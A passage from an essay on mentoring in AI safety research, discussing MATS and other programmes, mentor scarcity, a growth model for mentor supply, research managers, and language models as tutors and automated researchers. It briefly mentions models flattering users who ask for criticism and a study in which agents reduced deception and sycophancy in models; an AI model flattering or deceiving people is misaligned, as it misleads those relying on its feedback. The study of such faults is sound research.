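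MATS selects mentors as a "diverse portfolio of research bets", so the value of adding one depends on what the others already work on. Each fellow can then specialise while the cohort covers many approaches, but only if the portfolio is varied. In summer 2023, about a third of final projects involved tests or demonstrations of AI behaviour and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. A reader worried that MATS was neglecting more speculative work in favour of projects with clear feedback. MATS replied that it was mainly a programme for alignment research on current kinds of AI. After the following winter's cohort, however, MATS said it planned to reduce the large share of interpretability.

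A fellow in a varied cohort may still hear mostly one mentor's views. In 2023 MATS told its fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentor saw the field without assuming the mentor was right. It also mixed fellows from different streams in housing and discussion groups, and several changed mentors when their interests diverged. Wentworth guessed that newcomers would mature more slowly working at organisations with one specific agenda than at those whose researchers disagreed about alignment, which supports this kind of mixing.

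Roman Leventov, an engineer who writes about alignment, also criticised apprenticeship in *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023), which uses the programme's former name. Universities expect students to pick up the philosophy of science, including how to judge evidence and choose methods, from their advisers by "osmosis". Leventov thought this depended too much on the quality of the adviser and took longer than a programme of a few months allowed. He wanted seminars, however, rather than solitary study. Kidd replied that MATS already ran workshops on research strategy and supported many research agendas because different ones might prove useful in different futures.

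Leventov also rejects the premise that the field needs many more approaches. He suggested that five to seven, or even fewer, would be best, because a handful of sound theories used together would cover most of the problem. He has made the same objection to the idea that independent researchers help by adding new approaches. If he is right, the calculation with ten approaches overstates the value of variety, because the field would need several approaches to work together, not just one to succeed. The field would then gain more from people who develop existing ideas, as apprentices usually do.

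### Learning to choose

A mentor who chooses the problem and corrects the direction may leave the fellow with little practice at either. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that three-month projects are often too short for employers to distinguish independent researchers from people who work well only under close supervision. This does not show that mentors make fellows dependent, but it does mean that employers can learn little from a good fellowship paper about whether the fellow could have chosen the problem or changed course alone.

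Research on academic careers gives some support to early independence. Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022), in *Should young computer scientists stop collaborating with their doctoral advisors?*, used three datasets on academic lineages and publications to sort computer scientists into three groups:

- Highly independent researchers stopped working with their adviser almost as soon as they graduated.
- Moderately independent researchers reduced the collaboration over about five years.
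- Weakly independent researchers continued it for at least ten years.

The highly independent group did best on citation-based measures. But researchers with plenty of ideas and other collaborators have less reason to keep working with their adviser, so leaving may be a sign of ability rather than a cause of success. *Young scientists should be encouraged to stop collaborating with their doctoral advisors* (2022), a blog post about the paper, also mentions a study that seems to point the other way. In that study, junior researchers who wrote papers with top scientists kept an advantage over their peers for the rest of their careers.

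The two results are compatible if a young researcher benefits from a strong senior colleague early on and from independence later. Everyone in Rosenfeld and Maksimov's groups had completed a doctorate under an adviser, so their study is relevant to when to leave a mentor but provides no evidence about people who never had one.

Mentors can also hand over decisions gradually. Wentworth's trouble with his own apprentice came from giving him too much freedom at the start. One month into the in-person phase, MATS asked its 2023 fellows to write a plan explaining which danger their project addressed, how it would help and what they would produce. Fellows who write such a plan have to defend their choice of project, even if the mentor suggested the problem. Wentworth proposes tracking how often newcomers change projects or ideas, since people who are revising their view of the field will usually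 revise their plans too. He warns that this measure would stop working if people aimed for it.

### What a beginner can learn alone

Most of the skills a beginner learns first are easier to practise alone than choosing a problem is. Nanda has published a plan for learning mechanistic interpretability, last updated in September 2025, that is mostly for people without a mentor.

| Stage | Length | What the beginner does |
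|---|---|---|
| Basics | A month at most | Codes a simple language model, learns the main techniques for examining models, and reads some papers alongside |
| Small projects | Two to four weeks | Does throwaway projects of one to five days, and spends at least an hour reviewing each |
| Larger projects | Open-ended | Works in sprints of one to two weeks, and changes project after each sprint unless the current one looks truly promising |

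The stages progress from short feedback loops to long ones. In the small projects, a beginner who has learned nothing in two hours should try another approach. They can tell they are stuck without help, and a bad choice wastes an afternoon. Nanda doesn't ask them to pay much attention to choosing good problems and writing up results until the last stage.

He also suggests that beginners explain a technique to a language model and ask for criticism, pretending that someone else wrote the explanation because the model may otherwise flatter them. In 2025 he thought models often beat novices but struggled to beat experts. Models have improved a lot since then, so someone working alone can now get much of the technical correction that once required a patient colleague.

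Nanda says interpretability is unusually easy to learn alone because it has plenty of teaching material, needs little computing power and gives quick results. So his plan is weaker evidence for learning alone in areas that lack those advantages, such as the conceptual work that Wentworth and Shimi want more people to do.

Nanda's advice to leave research taste for later applies especially to people without a mentor. He warns that novices often become confident in a research direction before they can recognise a bad one. But he thinks pursuing an idea with conviction once or twice and finding out it was wrong can be a good lesson.

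Nanda tells newcomers to make finding a mentor a major priority, and says that when he began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. But he warns that many mentors "are not actually great researchers" and may have poor taste, or taste that does not suit interpretability. A complete beginner would struggle to notice this. A few months of small projects would at least give them their own results to compare with a mentor's advice. Nanda adds that published work is also the best way to persuade a good mentor to take them on.

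In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Hobbhahn calls independent research "a temporary solution for a small subset of people". He argues that almost nobody with a family or an established career will accept the risk, and that most people are more productive and happier in a team. In his experience, which he calls anecdotal, women are less willing than men to work this way. Grants were also hard to get at the time, whereas two years earlier Wentworth had described a funder with more money than good projects. Hobbhahn had just founded Apollo and acknowledged his bias towards organisations. His objections mostly concern who can do independent research, and they would hold even if it were an excellent way to learn.

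### Whether the two sides disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because these writers are discussing different people. Nanda is describing beginners who are learning to run experiments and can start without anyone's help. Wentworth is describing independent researchers who have years of technical training and want to question the field's assumptions. Rosenfeld and Maksimov studied people who already had doctorates. None of this contradicts the claim that someone between those stages, who can run experiments but cannot yet tell a good problem from a bad one, would learn fastest from a mentor.

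People still disagree, especially in conceptual work, about whether newcomers should absorb an experienced researcher's view of the field before forming their own. MATS staff said in 2023 that they generally did not accept fellows without mentors. They feared that newcomers who learned nothing from experts would be naive and overconfident, but also that newcomers who deferred to experts would never question the field's assumptions. When Shimi designed Refine, he thought that knowing the field could help people start but could also limit which ideas made sense to them.

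After running it, he moved somewhat closer to MATS's approach. He decided that participants should have started by surveying existing research broadly, doing explicit exercises, and finding as many holes as possible in current ideas about alignment. Newcomers could do all of that with several teachers, or largely with one another. AFFINE, a later retreat for finding new ways to frame the alignment problem, relied mainly on participants tutoring each other, with mentors available for individual conversations.

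## Why mentors are scarce and how programmes stretch their time

Even researchers who want newcomers to think for themselves early on expect them to spend some time with experienced people, and that time is hard to get. According to MATS's analysis of its own selection process, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, or roughly one in 18, compared with about one in seven in winter 2023–24.

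Employers face the same shortage. From its 23 interviews in late 2025, MATS concluded that a lack of senior people to supervise juniors holds back technical organisations even when they have money. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of guidance falls. Some large organisations did have the capacity to grow, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. These findings are MATS's synthesis of conversations, and a programme that supplies mentoring has an interest in finding that mentoring is scarce.

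### What one more fellow costs

When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 mentors what they would give up to take on another fellow, 95% said time on their own projects and 20% said time with their other fellows. A fellow who received the median two hours a week used about 20 hours of a mentor's time over the ten-week programme, not counting the time mentors spent choosing fellows.

MATS describes mentor time as its limiting constraint, but that winter it was also short of money, so most mentors got fewer fellows than they had asked for. Many would have accepted another fellow even though it would have meant doing less research, so the 95% figure does not mean that mentors were turning fellows away. When Kidd was raising money for the 2026 programmes, he put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800.

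Some researchers need more of an expert's time than others. In a 2024 report for MATS based on 31 interviews, yams, Jones and colleagues distinguished "iterators", who run many experiments on established agendas, from "connectors", who link theory to experiment and open up new agendas. A technically able person can become a useful iterator fairly quickly, given a problem and a supportive community, but a connector learns mainly by arguing with many experts, most of whom are short of time. The shortage of mentors is therefore worst for connectors, the researchers Wentworth and Shimi most want the field to produce.

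### Selective employers and trusted references

Employers who cannot spare time to train people hire those who need little supervision, usually experienced researchers. Newcomers need supervised experience to get these jobs, but the employers lack the supervisors to provide it. A bad hire also uses up supervision that the employer can't replace. The people MATS interviewed therefore gave most weight to having worked with a candidate themselves, or to the word of a trusted colleague who had. They found this more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references helped little, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant. A known safety researcher who has supervised many newcomers can say how the candidate compares with the others.

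Such a reference can get a fellow a job even if the fellow learned nothing, since the mentor may be vouching for ability the fellow already had. Alumni careers are therefore a poor measure of what mentors teach. In a 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them, and 123 chose to respond. They mentioned increased skill 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times.

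Interviewees suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's taste, speed, communication and independence. Some also wanted four-week work trials, which could screen four or five times as many candidates as a three-month fellowship but would produce less research. Both ideas would help employers find good people but would not give newcomers more teaching.

### How fast the supply of mentors can grow

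Today's fellows could ease the shortage by becoming mentors. Suppose each mentor guides *k* fellows a year, and a share *s* of those fellows become mentors *T* years later. If no mentors leave, this year's mentors are last year's plus the former fellows who start mentoring this year. Once growth is steady, the number of mentors grows by a factor of *g* each year, where *g*ᵀ⁻¹(*g* − 1) = *ks*.

Suppose each mentor guides two fellows a year, and 10% of fellows become mentors after four years. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions changes.

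| Assumptions | Growth in mentors per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| Two fellows, 10%, four years | 13.6% | 5.4 |
| Four fellows per mentor | 22.0% | 3.5 |
| 20% become mentors | 22.0% | 3.5 |
| Two years instead of four | 17.1% | 4.4 |

Doubling the number of fellows has the same effect as doubling the share who become mentors, because the equation uses only their product. Either would raise growth more than halving the delay, unless each mentor produced about 0.6 or more future mentors a year, three times the 0.2 assumed here. If 5% of mentors left each year, growth would fall from 13.6% to about 10%.

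In practice, the share of fellows who become mentors matters most, because a mentor can't keep adding fellows without giving each one less time. A mentor who trains four fellows, each with a 5% chance of becoming a mentor, adds no more mentors on average than one who trains two with a 10% chance each. A programme that wants more mentors in 2030 should therefore care about how many of its fellows learn to lead research, not only how many it admits.

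MATS itself has grown much faster than this, from 7 mentors in summer 2022 to 100 in summer 2026, nearly doubling each year on average. Former fellows are probably a minority of these mentors. The online reference Longterm Wiki counts 213 MATS fellows up to May 2024, and if a tenth of them had become mentors, they would fill about 21 of the 100 places. The rest would have learned research elsewhere. Recruiting experienced researchers is quicker than training new ones, but it works only while universities and companies have suitable people. Kidd also hopes to start a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers, which could bring in more mentors.

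### Handing over the work that needs no expert

Programmes can also take less of each mentor's time. In autumn 2023, MATS tried having a staff member meet weekly with each fellow mentored by Ethan Perez. The staff member asked about progress, obstacles, computing needs and feedback for Perez, then sent him a summary. Perez said the summaries gave him almost all the value of his own one-on-one check-ins, and that winter MATS made this role, called research manager, a standard part of the programme.

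| Median estimate, winter 2023–24 | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Grant they would have accepted instead of a research manager | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Extra work accomplished | 10% | 10% |
| Extra productive hours over ten weeks | 10 | 4 |

These figures are people's guesses about their own productivity, and only about 15 mentors answered. Taken at face value, four hours is a fifth of the 20 that one more fellow would need, and even the mentors' mean of 8.9 hours is less than half. Research managers therefore seem to improve mentoring more than they increase the amount of it. More than half of the mentors said they probably would not have found time to do the manager's work themselves. Managers also hear about problems that fellows hide from their mentors, whose opinions affect whether a fellow can stay on.

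Good managers may also be scarce. When asked what skills their managers could develop, 40% of the mentors who had a manager suggested more research experience. In the 2024 interviews, yams and colleagues found that safety organisations developed a strong need for people managers and research managers as they approached 20 staff.

Choosing fellows also used to take up mentors' time. For summer 2026, MATS used a language model to screen out clearly unsuitable applicants and score the rest against set criteria. On the empirical track, about 600 applicants reached mentor review. MATS says applicants for the cohort starting in January 2027 may also face a standard test of research taste before any mentor sees their application.

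### Teams and less famous mentors

Many MATS mentors supervise several fellows on one project, so an hour with three fellows takes 20 minutes of the mentor's time per fellow. The largest arrangement is the "megastream", in which researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations share one application process and pitch projects at a joint session. According to MATS, each project has a primary mentor who makes the main decisions, and some also have co-mentors who attend meetings as needed. Co-mentors can give fellows a second opinion without taking more of the primary mentor's time.

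Mentoring people as a team works better for technical questions they share than for their individual weaknesses. Wentworth found that three people working together stayed more focused for the same amount of his attention. But in winter 2023–24, one mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after fellows asked for this through their research manager. These are single mentors' experiences, and they don't show how much each fellow learned under either arrangement.

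Another option is to work with a newer, less famous researcher who has more time. Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in 2025 that supervising well is "a very different skill from being a good researcher". He thinks the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst, because they are too busy or lack the patience to develop people. MATS reasons similarly when it allocates fellows, because giving a new mentor a first fellow can be worth more than giving an experienced one an eighth. Newer researchers can teach coding and experimental method, but they have seen fewer of their own ideas succeed or fail, so their taste is less tested. Employers who don't know them will also give their references less weight.

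### More mentors or weaker ones

The summer 2026 cohort was MATS's largest. MATS has grown mainly by adding mentors, not by giving each one more fellows.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 | 2.7 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The fall in the last column partly reflects co-mentoring, since two mentors may share a fellow. It still means that MATS has not had to stretch each mentor's time further, but the mentors it added later may be less experienced than the first ones. MATS also held its first autumn cohort in 2026 as part of its announced move to three fellowships a year, so it now needs mentors more often.

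Overall ratings show no sign of decline. Fellows in winter 2023–24 gave MATS 9.2 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, and Kidd later reported an average rating of 9.4 for a more recent cohort. But fellows can enjoy a programme without being able to tell whether their mentor has good taste. A better check would be to compare the later independent work of fellows who had new mentors with the work of those who had returning ones.

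### Language models as tutors

Newcomers can also learn from a language model without taking a mentor's time away from research. Nanda told Wiblin that anyone entering a field without using one is making a mistake. But he warned against using them passively, because a newcomer who asks for a summary of a paper can't tell whether they have understood it. He suggests asking for exercises and then for corrections. For important questions, he asks several models and has one of them evaluate and combine the answers.

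This is testing with correction, the part of Bloom's tutoring result that seemed most likely to carry over to research. It works best on material that has right answers. It is harder to establish whether a model can also replace a mentor's taste, and the evidence differs for each part of taste.

Models do worst at judging safety proposals. Claude Fable 5, the best model Baig and colleagues tested, matched researchers' preferences only 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Almost all the other models' results were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing, including those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 reached 69% when the two proposals addressed different questions. When both addressed the same question, models seemed to put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered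 it. A newcomer who had a model rate 20 project ideas, as in Olah's exercise, would learn little from the ratings.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models and 24 human experts could design experiments for eight AI research problems. They only planned the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). On problems like these, a newcomer choosing between Nanda's experiments A and B can now get a better answer from a model than from most mentors.

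However, the problems were easy to score, usually in under ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. The experts were also better at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. The experts' habit is easy to teach once somebody has named it, much like Wentworth's prototypical examples.

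Jaffe and Sherburn did not test the choice of problem. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer, examining more than 90,000 research proposals that six models wrote from the literature available in 2025. The models often found the directions that researchers pursued in 2026, but rarely their concrete approaches. Scoring proposals by whether they match later papers rewards agreement with the field, which critics such as Wentworth would not count as good taste. But experts who did not know which proposals were AI-written also rated the AI proposals below the human papers, especially on their chance of success. They gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that matched no human paper, so these were probably not opportunities people had missed.

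### When AI does the apprentice's work

AI agents can already make progress on some alignment problems without a mentor. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents search the literature, propose training methods and test them on ten measurable faults, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and the best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen. Starting the agents with human ideas did not improve their results.

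The agents' methods also beat those of 28 experienced safety researchers. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, against 20% for the proposals of six researchers. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Anthropic therefore sees the result less as a direct comparison than as support for having Claude find promising methods that people then refine. The agents mostly improved on published techniques. Their advantage may come as much from fast feedback as from better judgment, and most of the hardest questions a mentor faces don't provide fast feedback.

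Fellows therefore still need a human teacher for the skills whose results are slow or hard to score: choosing a problem, judging a safety proposal and deciding whether a benchmark measures anything that matters. Mentors are also least reliable at these skills, as the disagreements among Baig and colleagues' raters showed. A fellow who takes coding and routine design questions to a model can at least save the weekly hour with a mentor for these harder questions.

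The people MATS interviewed in 2025 expected automation to make such judgment more valuable. They had found that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools because they notice and correct bad designs, while juniors often accept the output and build software that somebody must later rewrite. They expected demand to shift within two to five years from junior technical work towards research taste, strategy and the ability to direct AI systems. Part of that forecast already needs revising, because within a year Opus 5.5 was beating experts at designing experiments, which is one component of taste.

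Automation may also weaken mentors' reasons to take on fellows. In winter 2023–24, progress on their own projects was one of the benefits MATS mentors mentioned most often, and fellows supplied much of the labour. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, an average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the cost of the agent that wrote the code. A mentor who only wants experiments done can now have software do many of them for less, and will take on a newcomer mainly to train another researcher.
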